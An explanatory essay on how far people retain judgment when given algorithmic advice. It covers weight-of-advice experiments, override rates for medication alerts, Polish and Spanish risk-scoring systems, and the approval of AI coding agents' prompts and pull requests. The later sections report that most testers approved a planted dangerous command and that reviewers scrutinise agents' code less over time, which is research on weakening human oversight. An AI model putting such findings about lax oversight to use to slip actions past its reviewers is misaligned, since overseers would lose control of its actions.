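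Let H be the variance of the person's errors, A the variance of the advisor's, and w the weight on the advice. The error in the final estimate is (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the advisor's. Because the errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the final estimate is:

(1 − w)² × H + w² × A

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which means that −2(1 − w)H + 2wA = 0. Solving for w gives:

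w = H / (H + A)

If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the algorithm's have a standard deviation of 10, the variances are 400 and 100, and the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. Other weights do worse:

| Weight on advice | Standard deviation of final error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

A person who uses a weight of 0.8 is more accurate than the algorithm alone, so their own estimate still contributes something. Someone who uses a weight of 0.3, around the top of the usual range, would be more accurate if they copied the algorithm. If the algorithm improves until its standard deviation is 2, the best weight rises to 0.99, so the person's estimates should hardly affect the answer even though they are as good as before.

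The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a person's opinion of the advisor from the weight they give the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri model people as weighting each source by its perceived precision, so someone with a weight of 0.8 thinks the advisor's typical error is half their own, and someone with a weight of 0.5 thinks the two are equally good. There is some evidence that people respond to signs of quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effects from 129 datasets and found that information about the advice's likely quality was the only unique predictor of its weight. But people can also be responding to a label. In one experiment by Schultze and colleagues, participants gave about 11 percentage points less weight to an advisor described as ranking 78th than to one described as ranking 7th, although the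 same procedure generated both sets of advice.

The best weight in the example depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. People and algorithms often rely on the same records and may make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, and the person's estimate adds nothing to accuracy. With a higher correlation, the best weight exceeds 1, so the most accurate answer lies beyond the advice, in the range that researchers usually truncate.

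The best weight also varies from case to case if a person can sometimes tell that the advice is wrong. In a model of yes-or-no decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates people's readiness to accept AI advice from their ability to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. Mean WOA mostly measures readiness to accept. Two people who each adopted the advice on five questions out of ten and ignored it on the rest would both have a mean of 0.5, even if one had picked out the five good recommendations and the other had chosen at random.

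## What experiments on weight of algorithmic advice show about judgment

A lower weight of advice (WOA) indicates more retained judgment only if the person's first estimate came from assessing the case. A person who types a random number, sees the advice and types the same number again has a WOA of 0.

### The baseline from human advice

Researchers usually compare the weight people give to algorithmic advice with the weight they give to advice from other people. For human advice, the familiar range of 0.2 to 0.3 appears in a 2006 review cited by Løhre and Halkjelsvik, and a later meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues found a mean of 0.39. Both figures are below 0.5, the best weight when the adviser and the recipient are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Psychologists call this shortfall egocentric discounting.

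One explanation for why people discount advice is that they have better access to their own reasons. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, gives a second explanation, that people wrongly believe their own opinion is better.

Discounting advice can reflect judgment when people know the reasons for their own answer. Someone who dates the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls to 1950, because they remember that it happened soon after the war, has a reason to distrust a stranger's answer of 1920. But a person who assumes they know better will discount advice without needing to think about the question, even when their own answer was a guess. Treffenstädt cites research from 1995 in which people discounted statistical forecasts that were better than their own, even when they received feedback on the outcomes.

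People may also adjust the weight for social reasons. Experienced participants in one study gave some weight to advice from novices, and the researchers suspected that they were reluctant to reject help. In *Individuals Adjust Their Degree of Advice Taking to Impress Others*, a series of studies that mostly used simulated job interviews, people seemed warmer when they followed advice and more competent when they rejected it. A weight of 0.2 could come from someone who thought the advice was worthless but wanted to be polite, or from someone who thought it was right but wanted to look competent. Politeness probably matters less when the advisor is an algorithm, but people may still want to impress a colleague or supervisor who is watching.

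### The same number under a different label

In the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants gave the advice of 163 pounds a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. This was one of six experiments, published in 2019. Four of them compared the weight of identical advice under the two labels among members of the public or students:

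| Task | Participants | Weight, "algorithm" | Weight, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with advice from "another participant" | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the fifth experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the statistical model, and when it was their own, 66 percent did. Logg and colleagues also showed the dating task to 119 researchers and asked them to predict the weights. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

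The label experiments are evidence against reading a low weight as a sign of careful judgment. Logg and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so there is no reason to think that people who read "participants" studied the photograph any harder than people who read "algorithm". Yet the mean weight in the "participants" group was a third lower. Their final answers did depend more on their own first guesses, so in that sense they kept more of their own judgment. But the difference came from what they believed about the source, so it is not evidence of how well they had looked at the photograph.

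*Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies designed to produce algorithm aversion and then reduce it. Participants received feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect. Dietvorst and colleagues had found aversion when people chose between forecasters after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, but it did not appear in these studies. Participants discounted the same advice less if they thought an algorithm had produced at least part of it. The studies were also meant to test whether people would accept "hybrid" advice, which combined human and algorithmic estimates, more readily, but participants gave it no more weight than purely algorithmic advice.

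These results concern how people revise their estimates rather than which forecaster they choose, so they don't refute Dietvorst and colleagues. But they make it harder to attribute a low weight on algorithmic advice to a general distrust of machines.

### Professionals who discounted the advice

The sixth experiment by Logg and colleagues most closely resembles an expert working with an algorithm. They recruited 70 people who worked in US national security and compared them with 301 members of the public. Participants estimated the weight of a person in a photograph and gave the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. They then saw advice, labelled as human or algorithmic,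 and answered again.

The public gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic than to advice labelled as human. The professionals gave little weight to either kind, less than the 0.3 typical for human advice, and this made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the public did better when it was labelled as algorithmic.

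The professionals' lower accuracy doesn't settle whether they kept their judgment or only resisted advice. But if they had thought about their first forecasts, their final answers still depended on their own assessment.

It is more doubtful that the national security professionals also judged the advice. Professionals using special knowledge should have discounted advice on geopolitics more than advice about a photograph, where their work is presumably no help. Logg and colleagues instead report that they heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, which looks more like habit than judgment of each piece of advice. But four questions per person is too few to tell, and nobody recorded what the professionals knew about each event. The groups also differed in other ways (for example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the public).

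In hindsight, the advice varied in quality. It gave the Tesla target a 20 percent chance, and Tesla missed it. It gave the cyber sanctions a 12 percent chance, and they happened on 29 December. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. The Tesla advice scored 0.08 and the cyber advice 1.55. Someone who ignored both made a mistake with the Tesla advice and may have been lucky with the cyber advice. A researcher would want evidence that they had seen something wrong with the cyber forecast in particular before crediting them with judgment.

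### Advice that people asked for

People also don't always give advice as little weight as the laboratory baseline suggests. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found that contestants on the Norwegian game show *Alle mot 1*, who could win up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000), gave advice an average weight of 0.58. If a lower weight meant more retained judgment, these contestants would have retained much less than students answering history questions for small payments.

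A more likely explanation is that contestants decided when to ask. They could use each source of advice only once, and they asked more often when more money was at stake. They probably also saved their requests for questions they found hard. If so, a high weight would partly reflect a sensible view that their first answer was poor. Contestants who had won more of their earlier rounds gave advice less weight, perhaps because they had correctly judged their own ability, or perhaps only because winning had made them confident.

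Other features of the show suggest that contestants did not evaluate advice carefully. Family members and celebrities gave their advice face to face on television, where ignoring it would have been awkward. To win a round, a contestant had to come closer to the truth than the average viewer in Norway, so copying the average from their hometown would probably have put them near the answer they had to beat. Løhre and Halkjelsvik nevertheless detected no difference in weight between the hometown average and the other sources, though with only 147 pieces of advice they could easily have missed a difference. Estimates improved little after the advice.

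The advisors on the show were people, but people can also give an algorithm's advice a high weight. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a 2022 experiment in which general practitioners read descriptions of patients, estimated the probability of cancer and then saw a validated risk algorithm's estimate, which they gave a weight of 0.54. Moving about halfway toward a validated tool's estimate seems reasonable, and it is hard to see why a doctor who gave it a weight of 0.2 would deserve more credit for judgment.

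### Advice that people know is useless

People give weight to advice even when they are told it is useless, so a weight above zero may not mean that they found something in it worth using. In four experiments reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) introduced advice to participants as useless. Participants still moved toward it, even when the researchers controlled for how much they had intended to use it. Schultze's dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010), had also found that people could not completely discount such advice.

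The explanation in the 2017 experiments is anchoring, the tendency of a number a person has just seen to pull their estimate toward it. The size of this pull did not depend on the quality of the advice, so part of any observed weight may simply come from having seen a number. Suppose a person gives a good algorithm a weight of 0.35 and would give 0.10 to a number they knew to be worthless. Only the remaining 0.25 could reflect their view of the algorithm. An experiment that never shows people worthless advice can't separate the two parts.

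Anchoring also weakens the case for treating small movements as considered compromises. A reviewer who moves a tenth of the way toward every recommendation may have weighed the algorithm's advice cautiously, but could just as easily have decided to ignore it and been influenced anyway.

### Advice from language models

In newer experiments, the advice comes from a language model, or participants believe it does. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, last revised 2026), Fu and Hanaki asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate what percentage of each of 30 news articles a human had written. Some articles were written entirely by humans, some entirely by an older language model, and some began with human text and continued with machine text. The students then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own.

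Students gave GPT-4's advice a weight of 0.59 and their fellow students' advice a weight of 0.33, although the two sources were almost equally accurate. Both missed the true percentage by about 28 points on average, and the students' own first estimates missed by about 29. If the errors were independent, a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible for either source, so the students gave GPT-4 too much weight and their peers too little. Since nobody told them how accurate the sources were, the gap must mostly reflect what they already believed about ChatGPT and about each other.

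In further sessions in 2025, Fu and Hanaki added advice from academic linguists. Participants gave a weight of 0.55 to the linguists' advice, 0.51 to GPT-4's and 0.32 to that of earlier student participants. The linguists, who had no financial incentive to be accurate, were off by about 31 points, so the most heavily weighted advice was the least accurate of the three. Deferring to linguists on a question about language is reasonable if you know nothing else about them, but it is a judgment about the source, made before seeing any of the articles.

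Even the ranking of advice sources can depend on how weight of advice is calculated. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, participants saw recommendations that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to a workplace AI, a personal AI or a human expert. Averaging each person's weight of advice gave 0.38 for the workplace AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. Fitting one weight to all the revisions for each source gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which puts the workplace AI first instead of last. The second method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. The choice of method could therefore change whether a manager concludes that staff depend too much on the workplace AI. The estimates were also imprecise, and each source appeared with different tasks, so the data probably can't show which source people relied on most.

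Moral advice usually contains no number, so Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, measured how far people moved on a 100-point scale between a selfish option and an altruistic one. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. In one experiment, 490 people answered the dilemma, tried an AI advisor on other problems, and then saw its advice about the dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the advisor to be useless on the other problems. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants rated the useless advisor far worse than the good one, but both gave the same advice on the dilemma, and that advice moved the two groups equally.

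The next experiment, with 663 people, suggests that participants were not ignoring the source and weighing the argument. Advice to sell to the higher bidder had the same effect whether the advisor gave good reasons or simply restated the dilemma. When the advisor gave absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated, participants moved about seven points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice if it seems good enough. On that reading, participants retained only enough judgment to reject advice backed by absurd reasons. Alternatively, participants may have already known why someone might want an extra $100, so spelling it out added nothing.

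The influence of longer conversations is even harder to summarise as a weight. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity after chatting with a language model, chatting with a person or receiving no advice. They rated the language model as more convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the three groups. The conversations may still have influenced participants, raising some donations and lowering others without changing the average. It is also unclear what following the advice would have meant. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but they warn that the advice a model gives in conversation may differ from such answers. Ibrahim and colleagues note more generally that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter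 of opinion, so there may be no single point for the user to move toward.

### Whether the weight varies with the evidence

Two general practitioners might both give a cancer-risk algorithm an average weight of 0.5. The first moves halfway toward its estimate for every patient. The second moves nine-tenths of the way when she has only the referral form, and one-tenth of the way when she has examined the patient and found a lump that isn't in the record. The first doctor's answers depend partly on her own assessment, but she would move halfway even toward an estimate that had missed the lump. The second doctor's weights are much better evidence of judgment, even though the average is the same.

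The link Bailey and colleagues found between the weight of advice and its apparent quality is modest. The mean weight was 0.32 for advice that seemed low in quality, 0.37 for medium and 0.48 for high, and some of the difference may come from comparing different people in different studies. An average that rises with quality also doesn't show that any particular person can tell good advice from bad.

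In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that had averaged the estimates of 314 people. The researchers put the best weight at 0.5 for the single person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The size of the crowd may not explain any of this 0.10 difference, because the word "algorithm" alone had added at least 0.12 in the earlier experiments.

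People may understand that an advisor is good and still not act on that knowledge. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes an experiment in which participants gave too little weight to differences between advisors. The paper attributes this to egocentric bias and to the difficulty of applying general knowledge about a source to a single decision. People tell themselves that the advisor knows more on average, "but not in this particular case".

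The doctor who has found the lump could say the same thing, and she would be right. Unlike someone making an excuse, she knows something specific about the patient, and she makes the exception only when she has such knowledge. Checking this requires many decisions by the same person and a record of what they knew each time. Varying weights alone don't show this kind of judgment, because the weights also vary for a bored participant and for someone who reacts only to how far the advice is from their own answer. Researchers can control the quality of the advice, for instance by mixing in some wrong advice, but controlling what an experienced doctor will notice about a patient is much harder.

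## What high and low override rates show

A doctor who finds a lump that isn't in the record can act on it by overriding the software. Hospitals count overrides, but the count also includes warnings that doctors dismissed without reading.

### What counts as an override

An override rate depends on which responses count as rejections and which outputs the analyst includes. Suppose software shows a doctor 100 warnings, and the doctor accepts 10, dismisses 30 and ignores 60. The override rate is 90 percent if ignored warnings count as overrides and 30 percent if they don't. CDS Hooks feedback omits ignored warnings, so an analyst using it would get 30 out of 40, or 75 percent.

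Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts for doctors. Their definition of overrides included non-response and limited responses as well as dismissals. This is reasonable for measuring whether alerts change what doctors do. It is less useful for studying judgment, because it counts a doctor who read an alert and disagreed with it the same as one who never noticed it.

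The override rate depends just as much on which outputs are counted. In a study of outpatient clinics, prescribers placed about two million medication orders and the software issued 157,483 alerts. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 52.6 percent, but only about four for every 100 orders. An analyst who assumed the software approved every order that didn't trigger an alert would conclude that prescribers rarely went against it.

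The meaning of an override also depends on whether the person made a choice before seeing the advice. A medication alert usually interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, so overriding it means carrying on as planned. A caseworker who starts from a risk score, or a judge who starts from a bail recommendation, overrides it by making a different decision. People who click through everything without reading would therefore have an override rate near 100 percent with alerts and near zero with recommendations.

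### Overriding medication alerts

If a high override rate showed careful judgment, doctors would be among the most careful users of software anywhere. The outpatient study and two studies of hospital patients all found that prescribers overrode more than half of their alerts. The researchers also assessed how many of the overrides were appropriate:

| Setting | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
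|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinics | 52.6% | 53% |
| A 793-bed hospital, over three years | 73.3% | about 60% |
| Six intensive care units | 88.5% | 81.6% |

The intensive-care staff overrode the most alerts and were most often right to do so, according to two pharmacists who reviewed 2,448 of their overrides. Some of the alerts were mistaken. For example, when a doctor stopped one blood thinner and ordered another, the software could treat the first as still active and warn against combining them.

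A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't show that doctors read the alerts, because dismissing an inappropriate alert is right whether or not the doctor has read it. In an extreme case, doctors at a Boston hospital overrode all 37,100 kidney-related alerts that suggested a change of dose in 2017 and 2018, according to the health-technology news site EHRIntelligence. Researchers judged 12.5 percent of the alerts and 90.5 percent of the overrides to be appropriate. These figures would have been the same if the doctors had dismissed every alert without reading it.

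The override rate is also a poor measure of whether overriding was wise. In the outpatient study, prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-related alerts at nearly the same rate, 77.4 and 78.0 percent. The researchers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney overrides.

Some of the alerts that doctors dismissed were important. In the intensive care units, possible or definite injuries from a medication followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, the odds of injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. Part of this gap may still reflect how ill the patients already were, because the pharmacists' criteria included a measure of the heart's electrical cycle from before the override, and most of the injuries were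 a rise in that same measure.

A doctor who overrode one of the important alerts may have weighed the risk and misjudged it, or may never have looked. Asking for a reason does little to show which happened. In the intensive care units, where giving a reason was optional, doctors gave none for 72 percent of the drug-interaction alerts they overrode. When they did give one, it was "Will monitor" about two-thirds of the time, which a careful doctor might well write, as might someone who only wanted to dismiss the prompt.

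### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts because there are too many of them or because too few are relevant. The usual explanation is that constant interruptions overload people and repeated false alarms teach them to expect more false alarms. Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of fatigue, so it is questionable evidence of judgment.

The override rate is not a very good measure of alert fatigue either. Ray and colleagues found that only one of the 22 reviews they examined gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and that review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They suggest checking whether override rates differ between types of alert. If doctors dismiss every type at a similarly high rate, they are probably not distinguishing between them.

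*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in one emergency department overrode 63.8 percent of 102,887 alerts. The rate was 57.1 percent for the most severely ill patients and 68.6 percent for the least ill, and a smaller difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. This variation suggests that the doctors were not dismissing alerts purely by reflex. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than residents did (55.9 percent against 64.2 percent), which is evidence against the view that more overriding means more judgment.

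But reflexive responses can vary too. A doctor may have learned to dismiss duplicate-drug alerts immediately and pause at allergy alerts, without considering the patient in either case. The sickest patients in the emergency department presumably also received different drugs, which would have triggered different alerts.

Accepting an alert is not a clearer sign of attention than overriding one. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts, 200 of which doctors had overridden. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were irrelevant. The researchers chose medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general may be relevant more often.

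Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a large and lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. This seems much better than the raw override rate, since it accounts for which alerts needed a response. It also takes much more work, because someone has to review the patients' records. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

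Even a doctor with severe alert fatigue may have retained judgment over the prescription. The doctor chose the drug before the alert appeared and would have ordered differently if they had seen the patient differently. A high override rate is therefore decent evidence that the software isn't making the decisions. But alerts are meant to make doctors consider the software's information, and a high override rate doesn't show that they did.

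### One in a hundred in Poland

When people see the algorithm's recommendation first, clicking through to accept it produces a low override rate, and the worry is that no person is assessing the case. Poland's job centres are a well-known example. From 2014 they used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the system used 24 pieces of data, some from registration and some from an interview. About two-thirds of people went into the second profile, which received the most resources. About 30 percent went into the third, and job centres offered them little.

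Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's choice of profile. Early statistics indicated that they changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, the main reason was that clerks had too little time to consider each case, though they also feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later challenged a decision. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

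A clerk who had no time may never have formed a view of the person across the desk, while one who was afraid may have formed a view and kept quiet about it. Neither retained judgment over the profile, because the decision would have been the same whatever they thought, but only the first had stopped assessing the case. More time might help the first clerk but not the second.

The quality of the tool probably doesn't explain the low rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. In the government's evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed.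 Clerks who shared this opinion and were free to act on it would very likely have objected to more than 1 profile in 100.

However, some clerks could influence the profile in ways that never appeared in the override rate. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who criticised the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. Part of the explanation it gives is that clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it.

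Clerks had an obvious way to influence the computer's result during the interview. They asked people about their main obstacle to returning to work, then had to match the answer to one of 22 options. If a clerk thought a woman belonged in the second profile but expected the computer to put her in the third, the clerk could choose whichever plausible option made the second profile more likely, then accept the result. The log would show an accepted profile, although the clerk's judgment had determined it.

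AlgorithmWatch also found that practice varied widely between offices. In many areas the computer effectively made the final decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. In some cases staff adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. The 1 percent figure is an average across all these practices. It is consistent with staff surrendering their judgment in a great many cases, and the other evidence supports that reading for many offices, but the average can't show which offices or how many.

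### Ninety-five percent in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form with her, marking each item as present or absent, and a formula estimates the risk that the man will attack her again. The officer then arranges protection to match the risk, from occasional discreet checks to guarding her home. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that officers can raise the estimate by hand, but that a 2014 study found they left it unchanged in 95 percent of cases.

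Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, uses the same figure in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and traces it to Zurita Bayona (2014). Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are delegating their agency to the system. It adds that workload may make officers less willing to question the score.

However, Eticas gives the figure in two forms that mean different things. It first says that the score remains unaltered 95 percent of the time, and later that 95 percent of police officers chose not to alter it. If officers change 5 percent of scores, every officer might change one score in 20, and the whole force may be reading the results critically. But a few officers might instead make all the changes, and most of the others may have stopped reading the results critically.

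The figure also dates from 2014. In March 2019 the police adopted a new version of the form, which roughly doubled the number of high-risk cases. Officers may now have less reason to raise scores that seem too low, or they may have become more used to accepting whatever score appears. AlgorithmWatch in 2020 and Eticas in 2022 still relied on the 2014 figure. It doesn't seem to come from an opponent of the system, since *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on the police risk assessment by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists Zurita Bayona as a collaborator.

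If officers can only raise scores, an officer who thinks a score is too high would leave it unchanged, just as one who agrees with it would. The 95 percent would then include some disagreement that officers had no way to record.

Keeping a risk score instead of overriding it can have terrible consequences. In February 2018 a psychologist in Castellón reported threats from her husband, and the police report rated the risk as low. A judge relied partly on that rating when refusing to stop him from seeing their children. Seven months later he killed their two daughters. It is unclear whether the officer had judged the risk to be low or had just passed on the score.

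### When few overrides are to be expected

A defender of VioGén could reply that officers have little reason to override a good tool. A 2017 study by the psychologist in charge of the system and his team measured how well it predicted new violence, using the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case that led to new violence scored higher than a randomly chosen case that did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. VioGén's results ranged from 0.658 to 0.8, so it does much better than chance but still ranks many pairs of cases wrongly.

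The formula is far from accurate enough to rule out reasonable disagreement. But its accuracy doesn't determine how often an attentive officer would disagree with it. If police are trained to look for the same signs of danger that the formula counts, such as weapons or jealousy, they will often reach the same answer as the formula, and both will often be wrong in the same cases. A mediocre tool can therefore have a low override rate among people who are thinking carefully.

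An even simpler example is software that encodes a rule its users already follow. Suppose anyone over 67 with 35 years of contributions qualifies for a pension. A program checks both conditions, and a clerk checks them again by hand. If the records are right, the clerk may review 10,000 applications without overriding the program and still have retained judgment over every one.

VioGén partly works this way because the officer fills in the form. An officer who believes the woman's account of past threats will presumably mark more items as present, which will raise the score. The officer's judgment therefore affects the result before there is anything to override. How reassuring this is depends on how well the officer asks the questions, and AlgorithmWatch reports criticism that few officers have enough training in gender violence.

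A low override rate is much more worrying when there is separate reason to think that people would often have disagreed with the algorithm. In Poland, the clerks' complaints about the algorithm are such a reason. The Spanish evidence is weaker because it is mostly the 95 percent figure and general concerns about training and workload.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Programmers who use AI agents can give approval far more often than a job-centre clerk. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a language model that writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission before it acts. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

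Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests that many users are approving prompts reflexively, but it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. As with the pension clerk, a careful user might approve nearly all of those. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans that the same agent presents for approval. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than prompts, since a plan contains more to disagree with. A user might want a different design for a website, for example, but few would object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

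Anthropic has better evidence than the approval rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, most of the testers probably weren't reading the prompts.

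The 97 percent also excludes actions users were never asked to approve. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated checks the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Users in this mode see far fewer prompts, and the ones they do see often appear because the check has blocked something. The rejection rate for these remaining prompts could rise a lot even if users were no more careful than before.

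More experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News, reporting on a February 2026 Anthropic study, says that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Interruptions rise from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that some of the shift toward automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they dislike.

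This looks like a move from what Baum and Laux call a gate to what they call a switch, but it doesn't have to mean less control. Someone can approve a prompt without thinking, because the work is blocked until they answer. An interruption is unprompted, so a user who interrupts has probably been watching and seen something they didn't like. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. A single interruption is therefore better evidence of judgment than a single approval, and very little is lost when users stop giving reflexive approvals.

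But the rise from 5 to 9 percent of turns may not mean that users stop a larger share of the agent's actions, because a turn can contain one action or dozens. Suppose a new user's turns average five actions and an experienced user's average 20. Over 100 turns, the new user interrupts five times in 500 actions (1 percent), and the experienced user nine times in 2,000 (0.45 percent). People who reach 750 sessions may also give the agent harder tasks, where more goes wrong.

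An interruption also has to come in time. A user who watches the agent spend ten minutes rewriting a page of code can stop it and undo the damage, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Whether users can control an agent by interrupting it therefore depends on whether they are at the screen and whether its mistakes are slow or reversible, and the interruption rate doesn't measure either.

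### Approving more over time

People also often check an agent's work after it has finished. On the code-sharing site GitHub, an agent can propose a change to a project, called a pull request, and a human reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, 11,429 reviews in all. They divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent.

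The override rate calculated from these figures depends on what counts as an override. In the last tenth, it was 5.6 percent counting only requests for changes and 57.6 percent counting everything short of approval. The rate moves in the same direction under both definitions, and following the same people over time rules out the explanation that lenient reviewers joined later.

Yu and colleagues consider whether reviewers had come to trust the agents for good reason, were approving things to clear a backlog, or had stopped looking closely. They favour the last explanation, partly because reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comments also tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approvals had risen most.

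A drop in comments is weaker evidence of reduced scrutiny than it looks, because reviewers often comment to request changes. They would write fewer comments if the code got better, even if they read every line. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) used the same collection of reviews and found no significant steady decline in how varied, technical or constructive the comments were. Another method did detect changes in individual reviewers' style, but those changes don't necessarily mean that the reviewers scrutinized the code less.

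Easier work and general leniency are less likely explanations for the rise, because the typical proposal did not get smaller and approval of human programmers' proposals in the same projects fell over the same months. But the companies updated their agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality. Their data therefore can't easily distinguish a reviewer who approved more because the agents had improved from one who had stopped checking.

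## Why agreement cannot tell concurrence from surrendered judgment

Override rates depend both on how often people disagree with an algorithm and on what they do when they disagree, so a rate can fall for different reasons. A reviewer may approve more of the code that agents write because the agents have improved and the reviewer disagrees with them less often. Another reviewer may approve more because they have stopped checking, even though they would still disagree just as often if they looked.

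### One rate from two quantities

Let d be the share of cases in which the person's independent judgment differs from the algorithm's output. Let g be conditional reliance, the probability that the person adopts the algorithm's answer when it differs from their independent judgment. The person rejects the output in the remaining 1 − g of disagreements. If they never override an output they agree with, then:

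override rate = d(1 − g)

Suppose three officials each handle 1,000 cases:

| d | g | Disagreements | Adopts the algorithm's answer | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 50 |

All three officials have an override rate of 5 percent, with 950 logged acceptances each. The first official overrode the advice every time their own view differed from it. The third accepted advice that went against their own view in 450 cases, nearly half of their acceptances.

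*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only for cases where the person and the AI recommend different things, because otherwise choosing one recommendation is the same as choosing the other. It then uses this definition to distinguish losses caused by relying too much or too little on the AI from losses caused by misjudging which recommendation is better. The framework assumes that the researcher knows what the person would have recommended before seeing the AI's answer, which most workplace logs leave out.

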